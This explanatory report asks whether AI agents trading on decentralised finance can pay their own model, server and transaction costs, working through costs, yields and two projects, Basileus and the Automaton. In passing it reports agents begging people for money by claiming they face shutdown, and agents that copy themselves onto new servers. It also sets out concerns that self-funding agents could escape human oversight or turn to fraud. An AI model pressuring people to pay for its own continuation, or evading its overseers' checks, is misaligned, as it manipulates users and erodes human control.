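# Can AI agents that trade on decentralised finance pay their own running costs?

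## What a self-funding agent is and how decentralised finance works

A self-funding agent is an AI agent whose own revenue covers its operating costs over a stated period, with no one topping up its wallet. The agents in this report hold cryptocurrency and try to earn more through decentralised finance (DeFi), which consists of lending, trading and other financial services run by programs on a public blockchain. Their earnings have to cover the language model that makes their decisions, the server they run on and their transaction fees.

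Interest in such agents is recent. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, wrote that the number of agents using cryptocurrency had grown very rapidly within a year. Some builders now advertise an agent that "pays for itself". That phrase can mean at least four different things, and even for a small agent, the strongest meaning can require several thousand dollars more than the weakest.

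### Agents, keys and contracts

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and providers usually charge for it by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. (Units of cryptocurrency are also tokens. The two senses have nothing to do with each other.)

An agent consists of a model and ordinary code that calls it in a loop. The code sends the model a goal and a description of the current situation, and the model returns an action. The code carries out that action with a tool, such as a web search, a script or a payment, and includes the result in the next request. Agents that manage money often work in rounds called wake cycles, in which they wake, read balances and prices, decide, act and sleep. Each cycle costs money, even when the agent decides to do nothing.

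*SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), defines an "autonomous financial agent" as software that runs on a language model, holds its own assets, plans and executes transactions without a human approving each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This definition excludes chatbots that only give advice, assistants that wait for a person to confirm, and older trading bots that follow fixed rules. Fixed-rule bots have no inference bill, so where fixed rules would work equally well, using a language model only adds cost.

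A blockchain is a shared record of balances and transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Money on a blockchain is held at an address, and moving it requires a signature made with a private key, which is a long secret number. A wallet is software that stores the key and signs with it. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who or what made it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) therefore describes signing power as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds the key controls the money.

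Banks, by contrast, must identify account holders under know-your-customer rules, and a program has no identity papers. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and so has a commercial interest in the matter, concludes that AI systems cannot open bank accounts but can operate crypto wallets, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Is Not Convinced AI Agents Are Ready*. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because programs already have access to conventional payment systems, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Marino and Juels list several products through which agents buy things over ordinary payment networks. However, those accounts still depend on an identified customer, which a new wallet does not require.

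Payments are also irreversible once the network has accepted them. Marino and Juels describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in the cryptocurrency SOL but sent tokens worth $450,000 instead.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. It can hold a balance, anyone can call its functions, and it pays out according to its code, which usually even its author can't change once it is deployed. Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of such contracts, so a program that can sign a transaction can deposit, borrow or trade on the same terms as a person, without an application form. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, put the assets held in blockchain applications at over $100 billion.

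The law does not recognise software as a legal actor, so it is hard to see how an agent could own its money, although the Ethereum project's introductory page, *AI agents*, describes digital assets as "fully owned by AI agents". Some builders also set up wallets so that people keep control over the money. *Agentic wallet contracts*, documentation from the blockchain network TON, describes a wallet for which the agent and its owner hold separate keys. The agent's key can spend everything in the wallet, but the owner can withdraw the funds or switch the agent off at any time. Coinbase's agent wallets let the user cap spending per session and per transaction, according to PYMNTS in *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Allen and colleagues say it is a common misconception in the field that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet automates payment, they argue, but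 whoever runs the server can still turn the agent off.

### The parts of DeFi that matter here

Stablecoins are tokens that aim to hold the value of a currency. Agents most often hold USDC, which follows the US dollar and so suits an agent whose bills are in dollars. Circle, the company behind USDC, can freeze tokens and does so when sanctions require it, so the company keeps some control over this money even when it is used in decentralised finance. Software also usually pays in stablecoins over x402, a payment standard that lets web servers charge a small amount per request.

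Gas is the fee a blockchain charges for a transaction. It rises with the amount of computation and with demand from other users, and the sender often owes it even if the transaction fails. The fee does not depend on the amount traded, so it takes a larger share of small trades. A 50-cent fee is 0.005% of a $10,000 trade but 5% of a $10 one. Networks such as Base bundle transactions and settle them on Ethereum, largely to reduce this fee. Gas is normally payable in the network's own currency, so an agent with plenty of USDC but no ether can be unable to make transactions. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure for agents, describes programmable wallets that avoid this problem by paying the fee in other tokens.

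A lending pool is a smart contract that takes deposits from many people and lends them out. Borrowers first lock up other assets worth more than the loan. If that collateral falls too far in value, the contract lets anyone repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. This protects depositors without requiring borrowers to identify themselves. Interest rates rise and fall with demand for loans. When borrowers have taken 80% of a pool and pay 5% a year, depositors earn 0.8 × 5% = 4%, less whatever the protocol keeps.

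On most decentralised exchanges, traders swap against a pool that holds two tokens, and a formula sets the price instead of a list of buyers and sellers. In the most common version, the product of the two balances must stay constant. If a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 USDC, the price is 2,000 USDC per ether. A trader who buys one ether leaves 99 in the pool, so the USDC balance must rise to 20,000,000 / 99 = 202,020, and the ether costs about $2,020 before fees. Ten ether would cost $22,222, or $2,222 each. Large trades in small pools are therefore expensive. Each trade also shifts the pool's price relative to prices elsewhere, and buying a token where it is cheaper to sell it where it is more expensive is called arbitrage. The people who deposit the two tokens collect a fee on each swap and carry the risk that the price moves against them.

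A perpetual future is a contract for betting on an asset's price, with no expiry date. The trader puts down a deposit, called margin, and takes a position several times as large. With $100 of margin at ten times leverage, the position is $1,000, and a 10% move against the trader would wipe out the whole deposit, though the exchange closes the position somewhat before that. Regular payments between traders on the two sides keep the contract's price close to the asset's. When the contract trades above the asset, those betting on a rise usually pay those betting on a fall.

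Prediction markets sell shares in the answer to a question. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 60 cents is a market estimate that the event has about a 60% chance of happening. An agent makes money on average only if its estimates are more accurate than the price by enough to cover trading costs.

### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the clearest statement of what an agent has to achieve. They sort agents into four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the money. An agent reaches Level 2 when it can hold and spend funds and its expected revenue covers its costs:

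E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Even then, the agent depends on one host, and shutting that host down stops the agent however much money it has. Levels 3 and 4 concern agents that would also keep running after losing any single host and adapt to changing conditions. Revenue alone does not give an agent these abilities.

R is gross revenue, which is what the agent earns before operating costs. For a trader, this means gains minus losses. An agent that buys ether for $990 and sells it for $1,000 has earned $10, though its trading volume is far larger. Gifts and the owner's deposits do not count, because an agent that lives on them still depends on sponsors. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on agents that beg people for $20 and say they face shutdown without it.

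On the cost side, C_inf is the bill for model calls, C_tool covers outside services such as paid data, C_cloud covers the server and storage, and C_tx covers the fees on cryptocurrency transactions. C_retry is the money wasted on model calls that led nowhere and requests the agent had to repeat. These categories will overlap when someone fills in the formula from real invoices, because a model provider charges for wasted and useful calls on the same bill, and Qu and colleagues mention model interfaces under both tools and inference. Counting each dollar only once matters more than which category it goes in.

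The E stands for expectation, an average over possible outcomes. An agent that meets the condition can still run out of money in a bad stretch. Readers of a builder's report are more often misled by the opposite case, in which an agent has a good month without meeting the condition.

Whether an agent covers its costs can depend on the period measured. Suppose an agent costs $4 a day to run and makes $150 on one lucky day and nothing otherwise. It covers that day's costs 37 times over, but it is only $30 ahead over a 30-day month and $90 short over two months. Costs can be uneven too. If a server is paid for a year in advance, the next eleven months show no server cost. The formula allows any period, so a report that does not give one, or that starts counting at the first winning trade, has not shown that an agent funds itself.

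### Four meanings of "pays for itself"

The ledger below is invented. The agent's owner has put $2,000 into its wallet and spent 40 hours building the agent, worth another $2,000 at $50 an hour. After the first month, the owner switches to a cheaper model. To keep the example simple, revenue stays the same.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on winning trades | $260 | $260 |
| Losses on losing trades | −$170 | −$170 |
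| Interest on idle USDC | $6 | $6 |
| Fees for answering data requests | $4 | $4 |
| **Gross revenue (R)** | **$100** | **$100** |
| Inference | $62 | $32 |
| Tools | $15 | $15 |
| Cloud | $12 | $12 |
| Transaction fees | $9 | $9 |
| Retries | $22 | $12 |
| **Operating cost (C_op)** | **$120** | **$80** |
| **R − C_op** | **−$20** | **+$20** |

*The agent has revenue.* This is true in both months, and the $10 of interest and fees would keep it true even if the agent never traded. Very little follows from this. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post, but they don't give the agent's costs. They quote roughly $1 an hour for running one cheap model, which would come to about $168 for a week of non-stop operation.

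*The agent makes a trading profit.* This is also true in both months, when the profit is $260 − $170 = $90. A screenshot of a trading account can show this profit, but in Month 1 the agent's wallet shrinks despite it. An agent can fund itself without a trading profit if it earns enough from interest or fees.

*The agent covers its operating cost.* This is false in Month 1 and true in Month 2. Over the two months together, revenue and cost are both $200, so the agent breaks even. Covering operating cost is the meaning of "self-funding" that matches the break-even condition, and this report uses it from here on.

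*The agent also repays its starting capital and its builder's labour.* The agent is nowhere near meeting this standard. With a surplus of $20 a month, it would need 100 months, more than eight years, to repay the labour alone. The $2,000 deposit is still in the wallet, so the owner could withdraw it at any time, but then the agent would have nothing to trade with. To return the deposit and keep trading with its own money, it would need another 100 months of surplus.

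Investors should care about the last of these, though a builder who enjoys the work may not. It also matters to anyone who wants to know whether such agents will multiply because they are profitable or only because people like making them.

### Why people care, and how close it is

Part of the attraction is cheap automation, since the owner would not have to pay to run a program that watches a market or sells data. *The Agent Economy* goes further and treats financial autonomy as what frees agents from human sponsors. Each agent would spend part of its revenue on model credits and on hiring other agents.

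Others find this prospect alarming. Today an agent stops when someone stops paying for it. Qu and colleagues worry that a self-funding agent could keep running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared, and may turn to fraud or spam if those pay better than honest work. When the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that finances its own existence, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that putting more distance between humans and AI was not good for the world. Cryptoast reported in *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* that Buterin also doubted such agents were independent, since their models belong to large centralised companies. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that an economy of agents could create systemic economic risk and widen inequality if it develops without deliberate design.

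It is less clear how soon any of this might happen. Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility", mainly because the components exist: wallets that software can control, model providers that take cryptocurrency, and servers that a program can rent. These components let an agent spend money, but Qu and colleagues concede that there is limited evidence of agents earning enough to support themselves over extended periods in realistic conditions, and that costs may exceed revenue in the near term. They also note the lack of comprehensive benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and operating cost together. They argue, however, that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time, and that running costs keep falling. That may be right, but falling costs also help every competitor, and when many agents chase the same price difference,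 revenue can fall too.

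## How an agent pays its own bills, and what the bills come to

An agent that pays its own bills receives stablecoins in its wallet from sales, trades or its owner's deposits. Each time the agent wakes, its code checks the balances, buys model calls, keeps the server paid for and sets aside some of the network's own currency for transaction fees (gas). The agent spends less when a balance runs low and stops when nothing is left.

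By February 2026, builders had combined all of these steps in two systems, Basileus and the Automaton, which appeared within days of each other. Both have a detailed design for spending money, but neither came with accounts that would let an outsider check whether the agents earned it back.

### Paying per request with x402

An ordinary customer of a model provider opens an account, enters a card number and receives an API key, which is a password that a program attaches to each request. The payment standard x402 replaces these with a signed payment. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which web servers have been able to send since the 1990s but hardly ever used. Cloudflare's *x402*, documentation from a large web infrastructure company, sets out a purchase in five steps:

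1. The agent requests something from a server, such as an answer from a model.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token, the network and the address to pay.
3. The agent's code signs a payment on those terms with its private key and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment and settles it on the blockchain. It can leave both jobs to a third party called a facilitator, which never holds the money.
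5. The server returns the answer with a confirmation of the payment.

In the simplest scheme, the buyer signs for exactly the advertised amount. x402's *Exact* recommends this when the seller knows the final charge in advance, such as for a file download. The scheme is a poor fit for a model call, because the cost depends on the length of the input and output. *x402 Protocol*, by the model-access vendor CheapestInference, gives the example of a flat $0.002 charge for a request with 100,000 input tokens, on a model that costs $2 per million. That input costs $0.20, a hundred times what the buyer pays.

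Sellers get around this in several ways. Under x402's "upto" scheme, the buyer authorises a maximum and the server charges for what the request used. CheapestInference sells credits and subscriptions in advance. ZAN gives away the first model call and charges for each call when the next one arrives, according to its *x402 Payment*. So an agent that "pays per request" may be spending a prepaid balance with one company, and could lose that balance if the company fails.

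Gas, the fee for a blockchain transaction, causes a second difficulty. A call to a cheap model can cost less than a fifth of a cent, so even a one-cent fee would exceed the price of the call. Circle, which issues USDC, acknowledges in *Agent nanopayments* that gas normally makes payments below a cent uneconomical. With its product, the agent deposits USDC once, and the product then settles many small payments in a single transaction.

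### Basileus

Basileus is a kit for deploying agents on the Base network. Its builder submitted it through Devfolio, a site for programming competitions, in a category for self-sustaining agents (*Basileus*, 2026).

Each Basileus agent has to watch three balances. It pays for inference in USDC through x402, and for gas in ether. It pays for its server in a token called ALEPH, which it streams continuously to the hosting network Aleph Cloud instead of paying a monthly bill. The agent starts each cycle by checking whether any of the three balances is running low.

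In the *inventory* phase, a cheap model reads the balances and checks whether the agent has enough of everything. If not, the agent enters the *survival* phase, in which the same model can swap ether for ALEPH, withdraw USDC from the lending protocol Compound or rebuild the gas reserve. An agent that has run out of ether can't buy more, because the swap itself costs gas. The agent moves on to the *strategy* phase only when it has enough of everything. In that phase, a more capable model looks for mispriced shares on the prediction market Limitless, trades them, and lends out spare USDC.

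An early version used Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-priced Anthropic model, for everything and went through its USDC too fast, so the builder switched to two models. The later version runs routine checks on GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and leaves trading decisions to xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which the builder says is 10 to 50 times cheaper than the best models for financial work. Using ordinary code for the routine checks might have saved more. A few lines could compare three balances with three minimum levels at no cost per cycle and without errors in reading the numbers.

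The builder also found that x402 paid for inference without showing what each cycle cost, and wrote a tracker to link each payment to the action it paid for. This tracker is probably the most useful part of Basileus for finding out whether an agent covers its costs, because it automatically records the cost side of the accounts.

According to the builder, agents cover their costs through trading profits and interest, "achieving economic self-sustainability", but the entry gives no figures for revenue or total cost, and no period. Early agents, according to the entry, either hoarded their money and never traded, or traded recklessly and lost. Every agent publishes a summary of each cycle and has a public dashboard, so someone could in principle add up the results. The builder has shown that an agent can pay for its own model calls and server, but hasn't shown the revenue that Qu and colleagues'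 Level 2 also requires.

### The Automaton

The Automaton is an open-source program by the developer Sigil Wen. Its announcement on 17 February 2026 drew far more attention than Basileus did. On its first run, the program creates a wallet and asks its creator for a name and an initial instruction. It then runs in a loop, buying servers and model calls from Conway Cloud, Wen's own service, which accepts stablecoins and requires no human account.

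Its spending depends on its credit balance. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the introduction that accompanies the code, lists four tiers:

| Tier | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a frontier model and wakes often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
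| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

These tiers make the money last longer, but an agent reaches the lower ones because its best model did not earn enough, and a weaker model then has to earn the income. A successful agent can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy of itself on that server.

Despite the zero-balance rule, an agent that isn't self-funding can keep running, because the software includes a command that lets its creator add credits.

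Wen's launch site said that the first automaton was already running and that "It is earning", according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*. Conway Research's introduction gives no income figures. In an interview two days after the launch, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen reported thousands of automatons in operation but was vague about which of them made money and how, arguing that an agent with a profitable trading strategy would not advertise it. That is a fair reason to keep a strategy secret, as human traders do, but a weaker reason to withhold total income, which would reveal much less.

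Wen also said in the interview that the server credits he loaded, $1,000 at a time, ran out within minutes, and that he had maxed out personal credit cards to keep up. This was only a cash-flow problem if the agents had already paid Conway Cloud for those servers; otherwise, Wen was subsidising them. The interview summary doesn't make clear which was the case. David Christopher, who covered the launch for the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale (Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*).

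Later evidence is thin. The most detailed account is Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat. After more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, the agent had $7.61 in credits. It had started 371 child agents, none of which was still running. The causes of failure included network errors, timeouts and exhausted credits. The post lists revenue models "that actually work", including paid research and articles that attract tips, but gives no amount for any of them. It doesn't give the starting balance either, so the $7.61 could be what remains of a $10 deposit or a $500 one. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, a later Portuguese article on the project, describes only how an automaton could earn money.

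### The dispute over the Automaton

Wen argues that AI models are already intelligent enough to do valuable work but are held back by a lack of permission. Renting a server, buying a web domain and deploying a program all require a person to log in or approve a payment, because internet services are designed for human users. A wallet and x402 remove that step. Wen expects agents to outnumber people eventually as inference gets cheaper, with most agents failing and a few doing very well, much like start-ups. He accepts that things could go wrong, for example if agents use up users' funds or spend money on the basis of hallucinations, but he thinks it is safer for this to happen in an open-source project, where everyone can watch, than in private.

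Vitalik Buterin's reply of 19 February began "Bro, this is wrong". ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes him objecting to a longer "feedback distance". For now, he wrote, the result is "slop" that solves no useful problem for people, but once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, a longer distance raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humans. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that the less often human judgement reaches a system, the more likely the system is to pursue the wrong objective. Buterin thought the task of this era was to choose the direction of AI progress, not to speed it up further.

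Running costs are one of the things that now prompt that judgement. An owner who gets a $50 bill every month has a regular reason to ask whether the agent is doing anything worthwhile, but no longer has that reason if the agent pays the bill itself. The Automaton's rules partly make up for this by allowing only income from honest work that others pay for voluntarily, since a customer who buys a report has at least judged it worth the price. That check is mostly missing for an agent that earns its income from DeFi, because it can profit from a difference between two prices even if nobody has any use for the agent.

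Nader Dabit, a software executive, defended the project. According to Christopher, Dabit argued that crypto has always been about experimentation, and that most of the people who moved it forward did so by releasing something weird before anyone understood why it mattered. This is a reason to allow the experiment, but it doesn't answer Buterin's worry about where successful experiments of this kind lead. Christopher partly agreed with both. He wanted more such projects, but in controlled settings, and suggested that Ethereum develop a sandbox for them.

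Buterin's other objection is that such agents depend on the large companies behind their models. This fits a distinction between two things people call autonomy, which Allen and colleagues make in their survey for the academic research group IC3. *Intelligence autonomy* means acting on perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, and current agents already have a good deal of it. *Execution autonomy* means resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Smart contracts have it, but an agent on an ordinary server does not, and giving the agent a wallet adds neither kind of autonomy.

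Allen and colleagues do accept a more modest claim, that blockchain payments work the same way for an agent as for a human and are hard to block. This could matter for an agent that card companies refuse to serve.

Buterin's two objections conflict slightly. An agent's dependence on large companies makes it less sovereign, but it also means humans can still turn it off. Self-funding changes how likely anyone is to check whether the agent should be turned off.

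### What a wake cycle costs

Neither project published a typical bill, but it is possible to estimate one from token counts and list prices:

Yearly inference cost = 365 × cycles per day × cost per cycle

Cost per cycle = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Both prices are in dollars per million tokens. Output tokens are the ones the model writes, and they usually cost about five times as much as input tokens. Input still tends to make up most of an agent's bill, because a model retains nothing between calls. Each time the agent uses a tool, its code has to resend the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far in the cycle, followed by the new result.

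Tool descriptions are longer than one might expect. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts the standard set of tools for operating a web browser at about 6,600 input tokens per request, and the agent pays for them whether or not it opens a page. Suppose an agent has those tools, 1,400 tokens of instructions and 2,000 tokens of balances, prices and notes, which makes 10,000 tokens in all. In each cycle it calls the model five times. Each time the model writes 500 tokens and the tool returns another 500, so the next request is 1,000 tokens longer:

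10,000 + 11,000 + 12,000 + 13,000 + 14,000 = 60,000 input tokens

The agent has sent only 14,000 different tokens, but it has paid for 60,000. The tool descriptions account for 33,000 of those (5 × 6,600). In general, *n* calls that start from *B* tokens and add *d* tokens each time require *nB* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the calls more than doubles the cost. With ten calls, this agent would pay for 145,000 input tokens.

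Costs rise further if the agent carries its history over from one cycle to the next. The Automaton receives its conversation history on every turn. If the example agent kept everything, each cycle would add 5,000 tokens, and after 24 cycles a single request would contain 130,000. In practice, a builder has to shorten or discard old history.

Now let the agent wake once an hour, for 8,760 cycles a year, and start from a clean 10,000 tokens each time. The five calls produce 2,500 output tokens per cycle. The cheap version uses GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI listed in late September 2026 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens:

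(60,000 × $0.10 + 2,500 × $0.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.00725 per cycle, or **$64 a year**

The expensive version uses Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

(60,000 × $8 + 2,500 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.58 per cycle, or **$5,081 a year**

The same routine costs 80 times as much with Fable as with Luna. The cost is also proportional to how often the agent wakes. An agent that wakes every five minutes, as one that watches a market might, would pay $762 a year with Luna and almost $61,000 with Fable.

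These are the providers' prices, and an agent with a crypto wallet may pay a different price. Anthropic accepts credit cards and invoices larger customers. An agent that holds only USDC has to buy access to Claude through an intermediary such as Conway Cloud, which has its own account with Anthropic and can set its own price.

### Ways to lower the bill

The easiest saving is caching, in which the provider keeps text that it has recently processed and charges less when the same text comes back. With Anthropic, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back on Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. In the example, the agent stores 14,000 tokens per cycle and reads back 46,000:

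(14,000 × $10 + 46,000 × $0.20 + 2,500 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.25 per cycle, or about $2,180 a year

That is less than half the original bill. The saving would be larger if the cache lasted from one cycle to the next, but it expires before an hourly agent runs again, so the agent has to store its opening 10,000 tokens each time. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait, which might suit a nightly review of the agent's positions but not a trade at a price that may not last.

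Splitting the work between two models, as Basileus does, saves even more. If the example agent uses Luna for 23 cycles a day and Fable for one, inference without caching costs 365 × (23 × $0.00725 + $0.58) = $273 a year. The single Fable cycle makes up more than three quarters of that. The split only makes sense if one good decision a day is enough for the agent's source of income.

Prices also fell during 2026, though the size of the drop depends on the starting point. The table shows what the same hourly agent would cost to run at each price, without caching.

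| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Inference per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $132 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1.00 / $6.00 | $657 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna from 30 July | $0.20 / $1.20 | $131 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $6,351 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $5,081 |

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% three weeks after introducing it, which Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked partly to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Measured from the launch price given in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the agent's bill fell by 90% in under three months. But Luna was expensive at launch. The older GPT-5.4 nano, listed in OpenAI's *API Pricing*, had already cost about as little as Luna did after the cut, so an agent that always used OpenAI's cheapest model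 saw its bill fall by about half.

Among the most expensive models, the price of Anthropic's Fable fell by 20% in November. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had launched in September at double the list price of the company's previous flagship (Yotta Labs, 2026). It costs as much as Fable 5.1 did, or $6,351 a year for the example agent. Cheaper inference mainly helps agents that can work with a small model, and whether a small model can trade profitably is a separate question.

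### Servers, searches and two real ledgers

The accounts published by Kai, an agent that runs on a rented server, give some idea of the other costs. *Agent Economics* (Kai, 2026) lists about $30 a month for the server and about $55 a month for model calls, from six sessions a day at an average of $0.30 each. Each session cost much more than a Luna cycle and about half as much as a Fable cycle. Most of the model spending went on reading the current state and checking things, as the worked example would suggest.

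By its 79th day, Kai had received 19,950 satoshis in tips and 9 satoshis in payments for services (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). Even at $100,000 per bitcoin, that is about $20, against roughly $220 in costs over the same period. Tips count as gifts in this report, so Kai's revenue was less than one cent. According to Kai's page, the agent is "not self-sustaining" and its operator pays for the model.

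The second set of accounts comes from Sarah Kelly, an agent on iLands, a platform whose agents become inactive when their credits run out. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes buying an article from the agent about its finances. A day of activity costs from a few hundred to a few thousand credits, and a thousand credits are worth roughly a dollar. The agent's funds had come first from gifts and then from jobs within the platform, and Bronsdon's $8 was its first income from outside. If all of it reached the agent, it would cover between a few days and a few weeks of activity.

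With Kai's server price, the yearly bill for the hourly example agent looks like this:

| | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, without caching | $64 | $5,081 |
| Server at $30 a month | $360 | $360 |
| One web search per cycle | $88 | $88 |
| **Total, rounded** | **$510** | **$5,530** |

The search price is one cent, which is what both OpenAI and Anthropic charge. It excludes the tokens that search results add to later requests. The totals also exclude gas and failed attempts, which depend on how the agent earns its money.

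Inference makes up almost all of the expensive agent's bill, so caching or a cheaper model would cut it sharply. The cheap agent spends more on web searches than on its model, and its server costs more than five times as much as its model. At Luna's launch price, the cheap agent's total would have been about $1,100, so a 90% fall in the price of inference cut the total by a little over half. Further cuts in that price can save it at most another $64 a year. To get its bill much below $500, the agent needs a cheaper server or fewer searches.

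## Income from lending

Lending is the simplest source of income for an agent in DeFi. The agent deposits USDC in a pool and accrues interest every second, without having to predict prices. But lending pays little. At late-2026 rates, an agent that costs $510 a year to run, like the cheap one in the worked example, would usually need a deposit of well over $10,000 to cover its costs from interest alone.

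### How a pool sets its rate

The interest rate in a lending pool depends on utilisation (U), which is the fraction of the deposits that borrowers have taken out. Aave, the largest lending protocol, uses two straight lines that meet at an optimal utilisation, U_opt:

If U ≤ U_opt: borrow rate = base + slope 1 × U / U_opt

If U > U_opt: borrow rate = base + slope 1 + slope 2 × (U − U_opt) / (1 − U_opt)

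The second line is usually much steeper. Depositors can withdraw only the money that nobody has borrowed (EconoTimes, *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL*, 2026), so they may have to wait when borrowers have taken almost everything. A high rate encourages borrowers to repay and other people to deposit.

Depositors earn interest only on the borrowed part of the pool, less the protocol's cut (the reserve factor). RareSkills, a blockchain training company, gives the formula:

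Supply rate = borrow rate × U × (1 − reserve factor)

For Aave's USDC pool on Ethereum, the optimal utilisation was 92% in July 2026, according to Coin Metrics' *Why is Aave’s USDC Utilization Rate Spiking?*. Borrowers paid 4% at that point and 14% when the pool was fully lent out. The protocol's share appears to be about 10%, since that reproduces the rates on the data site Aavescan in October (4.74% × 94.15% × 90% = 4.02%). With these settings, and assuming a base rate of zero, the formulas give:

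| Utilisation | Borrowers pay | Depositors earn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 92% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 96% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 14.0% | 12.6% |

Compound, where Basileus agents lend their spare USDC, also has a bend in its curve but sets the supply rate differently. According to Compound's *Interest Rates*, the protocol's governance chooses separate curves for borrowers and depositors. The protocol keeps the difference between them, so its share changes with utilisation.

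An agent has no control over these settings, and they can change. In August 2026, a proposal on Aave's governance forum for a market on the Monad network would have raised depositors' rate slightly at the optimal point, from 3.24% to 3.31%, but cut it from 20.52% to 9.83% at 95% utilisation. An agent that relied on occasional spikes in utilisation for its income would have lost about half of it.

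### What USDC earned in late 2026

Most large pools paid between about 3% and 4%. The main exception was Fluid, a smaller lending protocol that paid an average of 7.32% on USDC over 30 days. EconoTimes' *Fluid’s USD Coin (USDC) Yield Averaged 7.32% Over 30 Days* (2026) attributed this rate to strong borrowing demand, including from large holders of bitcoin and ether. The lending market on the Hyperliquid network paid the least, at 2.75% according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Lending Market Shows $1.6 Billion Gap Between Supplied Assets and Borrowing* (2026).

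| Market | Period in 2026 | Supply rate for USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Aave, Ethereum | Year to 28 October | 3.54% |
| Aave, Ethereum | 30 days to 28 October | 4.11% |
| Aave, Ethereum | Latest reading, 30 November | 3.03% |
| Aave | July to September | 3.41% |
| Fluid | July to September | 4.93% |
| Fluid | 30 days to 30 November | 7.32% |
| Hyperliquid | 1 December | 2.75% |
| Compound, Ethereum | 30 days to 1 June | 3.37% |

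The Compound figure, also from Aavescan, is older than the rest. An index of several lending protocols by the data company Chainlink returned 4.09% on USDC over the year to 22 January 2026. An assumed return of 4% is therefore fair for an agent built that winter, and slightly high for one running on Aave now.

Aave's deposit rate can also vary with the time of day. Aavescan's snapshot for midnight UTC on 1 October shows depositors earning 12.67%, more than three times the yearly average. Coin Metrics found that the pool's utilisation had been spiking around midnight since May, and that by July one wallet was withdrawing about $190 million each night and returning it within the hour, which probably explains the high reading. The wallet appears to belong to a fund that has to prove its holdings every day. While the money is out, the unborrowed balance falls from around $210 million to as little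 as $33,000, and the rate jumps.

Depositors who stay in the pool earn more during the spikes, but only briefly. The borrowing rate averaged 4.20% over 24 hours in CF Benchmarks' *CF AAVE USDC On-chain Interest Rate Index* for 24 August, whereas Aavescan's midnight snapshots at the start of August and of September both showed more than 12%.

None of these rates is high for dollars. Asianet Newsable's *Circle CEO Seeks ‘The Happy Middle’ For USDC* reported that the US Federal Reserve raised its target range to 3.75–4.00% in September. Lending on Aave therefore paid about the same as short-term interest rates outside DeFi, or slightly less. A DeFi deposit also carries the risk that the protocol fails.

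### Break-even capital

An agent that lives on interest needs a deposit large enough for the yearly return to equal its yearly operating cost. That deposit is its break-even capital, K*:

K* = yearly operating cost / yearly yield

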